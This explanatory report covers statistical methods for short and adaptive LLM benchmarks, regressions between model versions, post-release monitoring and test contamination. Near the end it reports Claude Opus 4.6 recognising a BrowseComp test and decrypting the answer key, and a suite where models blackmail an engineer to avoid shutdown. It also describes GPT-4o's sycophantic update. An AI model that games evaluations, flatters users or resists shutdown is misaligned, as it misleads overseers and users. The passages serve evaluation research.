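Many short benchmarks use a fixed subset of items instead of an adaptive one. Critics have questioned whether these subsets need item response theory. A 2024 paper by Madaan and co-authors called it a "false promise" because methods based on it made scores noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for two existing methods. One of them, TinyBenchmarks, had a fluctuation of 30.5 with 100 items, compared with 19.8 for random items. They attribute the noise to the fixed subsets, because their own adaptive selection reduced it.

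Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, argue that estimating a model's full score from a few items is an ordinary statistical problem. The answers to those items are the inputs, the full score is the output, and earlier models provide the examples. Zhang and co-authors (2025) had proposed a simple baseline that picks items at random and fits a ridge regression, a standard method that keeps the weight on each item small. Bowyer and colleagues improved on it by choosing items that predict the full score without duplicating one another, and by including pairs of items in the regression. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the items, their method predicted scores and rankings better than the established methods. Two older methods also improved when their prediction step was replaced with the same regression. The new way of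 choosing items did poorly when there were very few earlier models.

All these predictions depend on patterns among earlier models, which a fix can break. Suppose every earlier model that passed item A also passed items B to E. A regression would then predict passes on all five items from a pass on A. If the developers train the new version on A and the fix is too narrow to improve the other items, the predicted score rises by five items but the real score rises by only one.

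### Unbiased estimates from unequal choices

Developers can favour informative items and still get an unbiased score if they select items at random with known probabilities and weight the results accordingly. Suppose a suite has 20 risky items and 80 easy ones. The developers include each risky item with probability 1/2 and each easy one with probability 1/8, and end up with ten of each. Four of the risky items fail and none of the easy ones do. The raw failure rate is 20%, but each selected risky item represents two in the suite and each easy one represents eight, so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8 failures in 100, or 8%. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, requires every item to have some chance of selection, so it doesn't work for Fluid Benchmarking, which always selects the most informative item.

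Wu and colleagues combine such weights with predictions. Their method uses earlier models' answers to predict the chance that the new model will pass each item, then uses each observed answer to correct the average prediction. Suppose the average prediction for 2,000 items is 90%. The method draws an item with a predicted chance of 60%, which was twice as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, and the model fails it. Dividing the error of −60 points by two gives a correction of −30 points, so the estimate becomes 60%. Single estimates vary widely, but they are correct on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that the predictions and probabilities for each draw use only answers collected before it. The method draws items with replacement because simple versions that draw without replacement can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

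In a replay with 2,200 new models and the complete records of 2,200 older ones, the method needed up to four fifths fewer answers than random selection. With only 0.1% of the records, its advantage over the best simpler method was modest and disappeared at the largest sample sizes. The 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point for the smallest samples. Even those samples had at least 240 answers, or 2.5% of about 9,500 or 12,000 questions. The intervals rely on a large-sample approximation. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with 1,200 answers, a simple interval guaranteed without that approximation would be wider than the whole range from 0% to 100%. A behaviour with 50 items has too few for the method or its intervals.

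### Deciding about an update with few human labels

Human grading is the expensive part of many suites. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, propose a procedure, SOLD, for deciding whether an update made a model better or worse by more than a set tolerance, or neither. Both versions of the model answer every prompt, and a language model grades all the answers. People then label one prompt at a time until the evidence is conclusive.

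Each prompt scores +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. SOLD corrects the grader's average prediction with each human label, much as in the previous method, and feeds the results into four tests based on e-values. Two test whether the change exceeds the tolerance in either direction, and the other two together test whether it is negligible. Each test must reach an e-value of 40, twice the usual 20, because at most two of the four can lead to a wrong decision. This keeps the chance of a wrong decision to at most 5%, whenever the labelling stops.

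The main difficulty is choosing which prompts to label. The usual rule, Neyman allocation, favours prompts about which the grader is unsure, because that minimises the variance of the estimate. Suppose the grader is 99% sure that only the new version is right, so it predicts a score of 0.985. If the true score is −1, the shortfall is about 2. If the prompt had only a tenth of the usual chance of selection, the weighting multiplies that shortfall by ten, to nearly 20. An e-value can't go below zero, so the test must limit how much each result can change it, in case such a shortfall occurs. This slows the accumulation of evidence even if none does. SOLD therefore gives each prompt a minimum chance of selection in proportion to how far its score could fall below the prediction.

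In simulations with 3,000 prompts and a five-point tolerance, SOLD needed between 23 and 159 labels when the two versions gave the same final answer to 85% of prompts. When all the final answers differed, as they usually do with free text, it needed between 128 and 1,535. Neyman allocation needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average, and random labelling without the grader needed 2.5 times as many. Random labelling with the grader's predictions needed 1.16 times as many, so most of the saving comes from using the grader rather than from choosing which prompts to label.

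A replay on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions gave similar results. Random labelling needed 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD without the grader and 1.4 times as many with it. No method made a wrong decision in 28,800 replays on this and a second dataset. SOLD reduced labelling much less when the true change was close to the tolerance. For four such decisions in the second dataset, labelling every prompt on which the versions' answers differed would have taken only about twice as many labels as SOLD.

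These graders were accurate. When only one of the two versions was right, the MMLU-Pro grader, Claude Opus 5.5, favoured it about 98% of the time. Zhou and colleagues cite a result by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that this kind of correction reduces the number of labels needed by at most half when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. Judging flattery is probably closer to that case than marking multiple-choice answers with a strong model is.

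SOLD's guarantee concerns the change on a fixed pool of prompts, and the only randomness is in which prompts people label. The guarantee therefore still holds if the developers have tuned the new version to that pool, but the pool would then no longer represent other prompts. For a long series of updates, Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the e-values with methods such as e-LOND to limit the share of discoveries that are false.

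### Keeping a growing suite on one scale

Item response theory can also separate a change in the model from a change in the suite. Suppose a version has ability 1 and the suite contains 40 flattery items with a = 1 and b = −1. The developers then add ten harder items with a = 1 and b = 2, and later release a version with ability 1.5. The expected pass rates are:

| Version | 40 old items | 10 new items | All 50 |
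|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 88% | 27% | 76% |
| Ability 1.5 | 92% | 38% | 81% |

The harder items lower the old version's score and can also hide an improvement. If a chart showed 88% for the old version on the old suite and 81% for the new version on the new suite, the model would appear to have dropped seven points even though it had improved.

The 40 old items can serve as anchor items, which developers keep unchanged to compare editions of the suite. In fixed-parameter calibration, developers hold the anchors' a and b at their old values, estimate each model's ability from the anchors, and then find the parameters of the new items that best fit the answers. If models with an ability of about 1 pass a new item 30% of the time and its a is 1, its difficulty b is 1 + ln(0.7/0.3), or about 1.85.

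Alternatively, the developers can calibrate the new edition separately and then link the two scales. Suppose the anchors' difficulties have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old scale, but a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the new one. Multiplying the new values by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and then adding 0.575 gives them the old mean and standard deviation. A new item with a difficulty of 1 on the new scale then has a difficulty of about 1.83 on the old one. The developers also divide the new discriminations by 1.25.

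Separately calibrated groups of items can be linked through shared models instead of shared items. ATLAS calibrated its large item collections in separate groups and aligned them using the models, all of which had answered every item. Developers who can still run old versions of their models can do the same by testing those versions on each new batch of items.

Anchors only work while their difficulty stays the same. To check an anchor, the developers can estimate the models' abilities without it and predict how often the models should pass it. If several recent versions should pass it 60% of the time but pass it 95% of the time, it has become easier for them. A fix may have targeted it, or it may have leaked into the training data. The developers should then stop using it as an anchor and estimate the abilities again. This check needs repeated runs or several versions, because one answer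 from one version is too little evidence.

It also fails if all the anchors drift together. If fixes made every anchor half a unit easier, their difficulties relative to one another would stay the same, and the new version would appear to be half a unit better. Only items the developers had not used could distinguish this from a real improvement.

### Limiting how often each item appears

In education, people who have taken an adaptive test can tell others what was in it, and the most informative items come up most often. Exposure control limits how often each item is used by sometimes giving a slightly less informative one instead. ATLAS chooses at random among the five most informative items at each step. Any given item then appeared in fewer than 12% of tests, and two tests had between 11% and 23% of their items in common. Fluid Benchmarking has no exposure control and begins every test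 with the same item.

A language model retains nothing from a test, but developers read the failures and may train on them. Limiting how often each item appears slows this but doesn't prevent it. An item with a 12% chance of appearing in each test has a 78% chance of appearing at least once in 12 independent tests. Items are more likely to repeat across successive versions with similar abilities, because their tests would draw on the same part of the suite.

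### Searching for failures and measuring how common they are

Some adaptive methods search for failures instead of estimating a score. A tester who finds a prompt that makes the model flatter people will try variations of it, and an automated search can do the same thousands of times. This is a good way to discover problems and to find items for a suite. But if the model fails on 60 of 500 prompts in such a search, the 12% failure rate reflects how well the search worked. The same model might fail on one in 1,000 ordinary requests. Weighting can't correct the figure, because nobody knows how likely the search was to produce each prompt.

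A search can still help with measurement if developers use what it finds to decide where to sample. Suppose they build a classifier from the failures and run it on last month's 100,000 requests, and it flags 5,000 as risky. They test a random 500 of those and a random 500 of the other 95,000, and find 50 failures in the first sample and one in the second. The estimated total is 50 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 690 failures, or about 0.7% of all requests, compared with 5.1% of the 1,000 tested. The one unflagged failure accounts for more than a quarter of the estimate, so the developers would need a larger sample of unflagged requests before relying on the result.

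## Records of what model updates break

Researchers have also recorded how successive versions of the same model answer the same test items. New versions regularly fail items that the old ones passed, even when the average score goes up.

### Equal averages, different failures

The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's passes that the new version fails. Suppose both versions pass 40 of the 50 flattery items, but the new version fails five that the old one passed and passes five that the old one failed. Both score 80%, and the negative flip rate is 5/40, or 12.5%.

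In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) ran the small versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two open models from Meta, on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Llama 3 got 951 right. Llama 3.1 got 277 of those wrong and about 259 others right, so accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, which a McNemar test can't distinguish from chance. But the negative flip rate, the share of Llama 3's correct answers that Llama 3.1 got wrong, was 29.1%.

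The old version may have got many of the 277 right by chance. If Llama 3 reliably answered some questions and picked at random among ten options on the rest, about 228 of its 951 right answers were guesses, and a new version picking at random again on those 228 would miss about 205. Related versions will often make the same guesses, so the true number is probably lower.

Sheng and Lu compared five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, running each question once at temperature zero. The table gives the range over the five updates.

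| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7 to 29.3 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4 to 47.2 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6 to 23.6 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2 to 55.2 |
| HumanEval | Programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4 to 25.4 |
| MBPP | Programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1 to 14.0 |

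Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips, which are problems the old version solved and the new version failed. Mistral 7B had the highest rate. Its version 0.3 failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that version 0.2 had solved, although its accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

Replacing another part of a system can have the same effect. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced the search method that finds passages for a model to read. On one set of 3,452 questions, the number with a relevant passage in the top ten results rose from 1,600 to 2,959, because the new method fixed 1,422 questions and broke 63. For comparison, slightly changing the old method's settings broke 20 or 23 questions.

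Some papers give negative flips as a share of all items rather than of the items the old version got right, which makes the figure smaller. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under the same instructions, 28.0% of the grades went from matching the human grade to not matching it. The paper describes this as a share of the old version's correct grades. But accuracy fell by more than 20 points, from 56–60% to 36–39%, so the 28.0% must be a share of all grades. GPT-5 Mini lost about half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right.

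The same update broke far fewer grades under different instructions, which had the model rate how well a passage answered a fixed list of questions. Only 11.5% of grades newly failed, and accuracy rose. Minor updates also broke fewer grades. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of grades newly failed under the first set of instructions.

### Predicting which items will fail

If developers could predict which items a new version was likely to fail, they could run only those. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that predicts these failures. They took the items that the old version had passed and fitted a simple statistical model to predict, from the new version's confidence in its answers, which of them it would fail. They then added one other signal at a time and checked whether the predictions improved on items not used for fitting. This added-value test screens out signals that only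 duplicate the information in the confidence.

They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen negative flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen item that still passes. Random guessing scores 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and signals such as how widely the model spread its attention over the prompt rarely improved on it.

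The likelihood drift signal measures how much more probability the new version assigns to its own answer than the old version assigns to that same answer. On MATH, it raised the AUROC by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and made almost no difference to the other two. On HumanEval, its effect ranged from −0.112 to +0.215, but each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips, so much of that range could be chance. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu conclude that no signal works for every task and update.

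Signals of this kind could help decide which answers people should grade first, but even a good one would not let developers skip items, because most require running the new version. The few available before the new version runs measure how sure the old version was of its answer. One of these, its confidence, had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but 0.44 to 0.70 on the programming tasks. The others apply only to multiple-choice questions, where they were not consistently better than confidence.

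An AUROC of 0.8 is still too low for choosing which items in a regression suite to run. If the confidence scores follow bell curves and the negative flip rate is 29%, running the half of the items with the lowest confidence scores would find about 81% of the negative flips. With an AUROC of 0.55, it would find about 55%, compared with 50% on average for a random half. Developers who can't run the whole suite are safer running all the most serious items and a random sample of the rest, because the sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many of the other items have failed.

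Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This repairs some negative flips but loses some answers that only the new version gets right. In three trials, accuracy changed by +1.8, 0.0 and −0.3 points, even though the researchers had chosen the signals after seeing the results.

### Regressions in generated code

Developers also update models by fine-tuning them or by merging the weights of several models into one. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares the Python code written by two models. Each model writes ten programs for every task. The tool runs unit tests to check correctness, scans the code for faults such as syntax errors, and times the correct programs.

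The table shows some of the largest changes, in percentage points of all programs unless otherwise noted. HumanEval+ has 164 short algorithmic tasks, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that are more practical and use many software libraries.

| Update | Benchmark | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin code | HumanEval+ | Syntax errors up 12.9 | Incorrect programs down 2.0 |
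| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | HumanEval+ | Incorrect programs up 18.7 | Missing imports or declarations down 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, merged with other coding models | HumanEval+ | Confusing variable names up 1.3 | Incorrect programs down 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | BigCodeBench | Missing imports or declarations up 51.6, incorrect programs up 12.2 | Duplicated code down 1.1 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | HumanEval+ | Slower code on 80.5% of tasks | Incorrect programs down 3.5 |

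The choice of tasks can reverse the result. GPT-4o wrote more incorrect programs than GPT-3.5 Turbo on BigCodeBench but 4.2 points fewer on HumanEval+.

Most of these figures are net changes, so they can hide negative flips. If 20 tasks newly fail and 30 newly pass, the tool reports only an improvement. The 80.5% for GPT-4o mini is the share of tasks on which its code was measurably slower, not the size of the slowdown, although the paper's abstract calls it a performance degradation of up to 80%.

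Abbassi and colleagues also tried grading with a language model instead of unit tests. It identified only 40% of the incorrect programs written by the original CodeLlama and the version fine-tuned on Kotlin. Its grades showed a three-point decline after fine-tuning, whereas the unit tests showed a two-point improvement.

### Unstable tests

ReCatcher's timings sometimes differed between two identical programs. Programmers call a test flaky if its result changes when the program hasn't. Test items for language models are often flaky because answers vary between runs, so a negative flip based on one run of each version may be noise.

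In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Cacioli used the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. The index divides the change in a question's pass rate by the standard error of that change, and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable. In this study, a question had to gain or lose at least two passes out of ten to count.

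Running each version once at temperature zero produced 329 changed results, but the ten runs showed no reliable change for 83 of them. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. For example, a question whose pass rate drops from 100% to 60% will usually still pass at temperature zero.

Some of the 425 are probably noise too. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions, although results vary most on those that a model passes about half the time. On such a question, two sets of ten runs of the same model have a 50% chance of differing by two or more passes, but only about a 12% chance of differing by four or more. About 70% of the reliable changes were of at least four passes, so most of them are probably real.

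Developers can measure the noise in their own suite by running the old version twice. Suppose it passes 1,800 of 2,000 items in the first run and fails 54 of those 1,800 in the second, while the new version fails 126 of the same 1,800. The new version then has about 72 more negative flips than noise would produce. To find out which items account for the excess, the developers can run both versions ten more times on the 126 items and compare only the new runs.

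Two runs have to be compared item by item. Yu and colleagues ran each version of Gemini Flash three times, and each version's accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across those runs, but some individual grades could still have improved while others worsened.

Removing unstable tests, as software teams sometimes do, would be a mistake in a behavioural suite. If a model passes a flattery item nine times in ten, the item may be working properly, and one user in ten may be getting a flattering answer. Developers can keep such items and record a pass rate over several runs instead of a single pass or fail.

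### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

No test in the launch process for the flattering GPT-4o update measured flattery, so running the tests more times would not have caught the problem. According to OpenAI, the model passed the existing checks, which included tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm. The trial with a small number of users measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, all of which flattery can improve.

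OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but hadn't explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company chose to rely on the good results from the tests and the user trial over the testers' impressions, and launched the model.

OpenAI saw the problem within two days of completing the rollout by watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the old version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

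Besides adding sycophancy tests, OpenAI said it would let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was an indirect measure or the testers' judgment. It also planned to let users opt in to a trial and give feedback before some launches. The account includes no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or whether the new tests would have detected it.

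### How incidents become permanent items

In training material on automated testing, Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for an incident write a test for it and that the test stay in the suite permanently. Under this process, the suite runs on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's configuration, such as its standing instructions. Someone has to review any change that lowers the pass rate before it takes effect.

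This routine works only if the suite covers the behaviour that changes. When Anthropic told Claude Code to be less wordy in April 2026, the company's test suite was too narrow to detect the loss of quality.

Other items start as exploratory tests of what a model can do and move to the regression suite once the model passes them reliably. A product team described in Anthropic's guide to testing agents runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions.

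Moving items because they passed creates the opposite problem to adding prompts because they failed. Suppose 100 items each have an 80% chance of passing, and the developers move those that pass three times in a row. About 51 will qualify, and about ten of those will fail in the next run. This looks like a regression even though the model hasn't changed. The developers can avoid this by running the old version again after the move and using only those results as the baseline.

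### Monitoring a model after release

A shift smaller than the one in GPT-4o could go unnoticed for weeks. Companies that use another developer's model may receive a new version without asking for one. Cacioli cites a study by Chen and co-authors in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

Sequential tests let developers check for such shifts continuously. Suppose a model normally fails on 2% of requests, and the developers grade 100 random requests a day to see whether the rate has doubled. They start with an e-value of 1 and multiply it by 0.04/0.02 = 2 for each failure and by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98, for each pass. If they raise an alarm when the e-value reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the failure rate is 4% from the start, the alarm takes about 380 requests on average, or roughly four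 days.

The test is slower if the model first behaves well for a while. After 1,000 requests at the normal rate, the e-value has typically fallen to about 0.002, and detecting a doubled failure rate then takes about 1,200 more requests. CUSUM, a method from factory quality control, avoids this by resetting the value to 1 whenever it drops below 1.

With resets, the lifetime limit on false alarms no longer holds. CUSUM guarantees only that the average number of requests between false alarms is at least the alarm threshold. At 100 requests a day, a threshold of 10,000 would mean a false alarm at most about once every 100 days on average, and detecting a doubled failure rate would take up to about 1,200 requests, or 12 days.

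Large shifts are much easier to detect. A sequential test designed for a drop as large as the one in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers would need only about ten prompts on average.

The failure rate can rise because users have started asking harder questions, even if the model hasn't changed. To tell the difference, developers can send the model a fixed set of prompts every day and compare each prompt's results with its earlier pass rate. If the failure rate rises only on users' requests, the requests have probably changed. The grader has to stay the same throughout.

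### Why the cause usually stays unknown

Most of these records compare whole versions that differ in many ways at once. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, it said the update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes, in what it calls an early assessment, that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

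When changes cause a problem only in combination, the cause is hard to find. Suppose an update contains three changes, and any two of them together make the model flatter people. No change causes flattery when tested alone, and removing any one from the full update doesn't stop it. To find the cause, the developers would have to test the changes both singly and in pairs. This is practical when the changes are sentences in a prompt, but it may be too expensive when each combination requires another training run.

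The fine-tuned models in the ReCatcher study come closer to isolating a cause, because each differs from its original only by extra training on Kotlin. Abbassi and colleagues suggest that differences between Kotlin's and Python's syntax caused the new syntax errors. To test this, they could have fine-tuned another copy of an original model on a similar amount of Python.

Yu and colleagues tried to explain negative flips by having Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new versions' written reasoning. Under the first set of instructions, Gemini attributed 31.3% of the failures to the new version giving too much weight to one detail of the passage. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand and found the classifications consistent with their own reading. These classifications can help developers rewrite a grader's instructions, but they don't show which change in training altered the model's judgment.

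## Records of test sets used for years

Machine learning researchers have reused some public test sets for a decade, so any damage from reuse should be visible in the results. The damage was much smaller than the worst-case bounds allow.

### Kaggle competitions

On the competition site Kaggle, participants submit predictions for a set of test examples without seeing the correct answers. The site splits the examples, usually at random, into a public and a private part. Participants see their public score after every submission and can use it to improve the next one. The site uses the private score only once, to decide the winner at the end. After a random split, the two parts are equally hard apart from chance, so a public score well above the private one suggests that repeated use of the public part has inflated the public score.

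*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Its most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In all but one of these, private scores rose almost in step with public ones. Some competitions showed a gap among the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public examples, but it was usually no more than about one percentage point. The most popular competition had over 35,000 submissions and almost no gap.

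The effect was probably not zero. In three of the four largest competitions, the two scores differed more often than a random split would explain, especially for the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The calculation also treated submissions as independent, although many were probably near copies of one another.

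The researchers set aside five competitions with larger gaps as outliers. One had a split that wasn't random, another had data from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 examples. These small competitions are the closest comparison for a behavioural suite, because each behaviour in the running example has only 50 items. But they can't show how much damage reuse does to a small test, because at an accuracy of 80%, chance alone typically moves a score on 100 examples by about four points. To protect against that damage, Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples, more than twice the size of the example suite at its tenth release.

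### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, had no private portion to check results against. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions. They collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested models from about ten years of research.

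Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance could explain only about one point. The newest models tended to lose less than older ones. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If reuse had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest time to adapt to the old images. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones, and the order of the models hardly changed.

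The new images were probably harder. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidate images, after paid online workers had judged whether each image showed the object named in its label. On the set made from the images that workers recognised most often, models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test set. They scored 11.8 points lower on the set meant to match the original images in how often workers recognised them.

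Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of that drop to regression to the mean. The ratings were noisy because only about ten workers had rated each image. The candidates for the new set were probably less recognisable on average than the original images, so their high ratings were more likely to be due to chance. In the first ratings, the new images scored slightly higher than the originals (73% against 71%). When 40 workers rated each image, the new images scored lower (80.7% against 85.2%). After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop.

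Developers can make the same mistake when they write new items for a suite. If they keep only new prompts that the model passes several times in a row, the model will fail some of them later, and the gap between old and new items may look like contamination.

Recht and colleagues also point out that their design can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's old score by the same amount. In that case, the newest models would not have lost more than the others.

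### Why reuse did little damage

One explanation is that the models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Models that make the same mistakes also get lucky on the same images, so testing many similar models is less likely to produce a misleading score by chance than testing as many dissimilar ones. With 50,000 images, the standard bound allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many.

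Similarity should also help with successive versions of one language model. In Sheng and Lu's comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the two versions were both right or both wrong on 82% of the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with the 57% expected if their mistakes were independent. But when developers fix particular failed items, the new version differs from the old one on those items, so similarity protects least there.

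Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers react mainly to clear new records. This applies less well to a suite with dozens of scores, especially if the developers also read individual failures.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, suggest that the number of possible answers also affects overfitting. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer to a yes/no question, but leaves 999 possibilities on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. They proved that the number of submissions an attacker needs to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. Their best attack on ImageNet raised the score by only about three points in 5,000 submissions. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined the maximum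 possible inflation for any number of labels.

Pass/fail items lack this protection because they have only two outcomes, and the developers already know which answers pass without having to work that out from the scores.

### How test items get into training data

The Kaggle and ImageNet records say little about contamination, which is a bigger risk for language models because they train on large parts of the public web. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic describes three filters for removing test items from training data:

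- The first removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test.
- The second is for longer items. It removes documents that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test.
- The third looks for canary strings, distinctive strings of characters that test authors include so that developers can find and exclude their material.

Paraphrases can get past all three. A 60-token prompt contains 41 overlapping sequences of 20 tokens. Replacing only the 20th and 40th tokens leaves one of those sequences unchanged, or about 2%, far below the 40% threshold.

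Anthropic found that rephrased questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had stayed in the training data, along with official solutions and answers written by models. On one question, the model's working led to 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model then wrote 237, the correct answer. This suggested that it had memorised the answer.

A model's answer to a behavioural item seldom shows whether it was memorised. A model that has memorised the approved response to a flawed business plan may give the same answer as one that detected the flaw.

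Models that can search the web may also find the answers during a test. BrowseComp is a set of questions that take a lot of searching to answer. According to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of an Anthropic report, Claude Opus 4.6 got its answers from material about the benchmark in 11 cases across 1,266 questions. In most of these cases, the answers had leaked in ordinary ways, such as through papers and blog posts. But in two runs, the model suspected that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, found the benchmark's code and decrypted the answer key. So few cases could hardly change the overall score, but filtering the training data would not have prevented them.

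Test items written after a model's training data ends can't be in that data. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) uses this argument for the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7, up from 69.3 for the previous model. The model may still have been trained on similar older problems.

### Seen items and faulty items

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, and said it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training, which can make their scores too high, and other tasks were faulty, which makes scores too low. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the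 other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for how often models failed them.

These two problems can combine. If a faulty test accepts only one solution, a model that has memorised that solution will pass, while a model that solves the problem another way will fail. A rising score on such tasks may indicate contamination.

Anthropic looked for memorised solutions when it tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of that model's system card, Claude compared each of the model's solutions with the official one and scored it from 0 to 1 for memorisation. A close match doesn't prove memorisation, because a small bug may have only one natural fix.

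Behavioural items usually have no official answer, but their grading rules can be just as faulty. In one τ²-bench test, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent and must follow the company's policies. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the original version. Anthropic then corrected several mistakes in the tasks and the grading, including the treatment of policy loopholes, and the scores rose to 87.8% and 77.4%, a difference of about ten points that the faulty items had obscured. Anthropic has submitted the corrections to the test's developers, but it made them while testing its own models, so an independent check would be valuable.

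Developers can find many faulty items by reading the failed answers, but this misses items a model saw in training, because the model usually passes them. To find those, developers need to compare the old items with fresh ones.

### Training on situations that resemble the suite

A model can also overfit to a suite when its developers write training data that resembles it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. One of the company's suites puts a model in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. To reduce misbehaviour in these dilemmas, the researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the model behaved well.

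Training on about 10,000 examples of scenarios like those in the suite reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the suite from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios like these didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits, so the suite scores greatly overstated how much the model's behaviour had improved.

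A different training set, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. These conversations are much less like the suite, yet they produced the same improvement on it with 1/28 as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broad automated assessment.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the scenarios that resembled the suite. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the suite, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on these scenarios. The released models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

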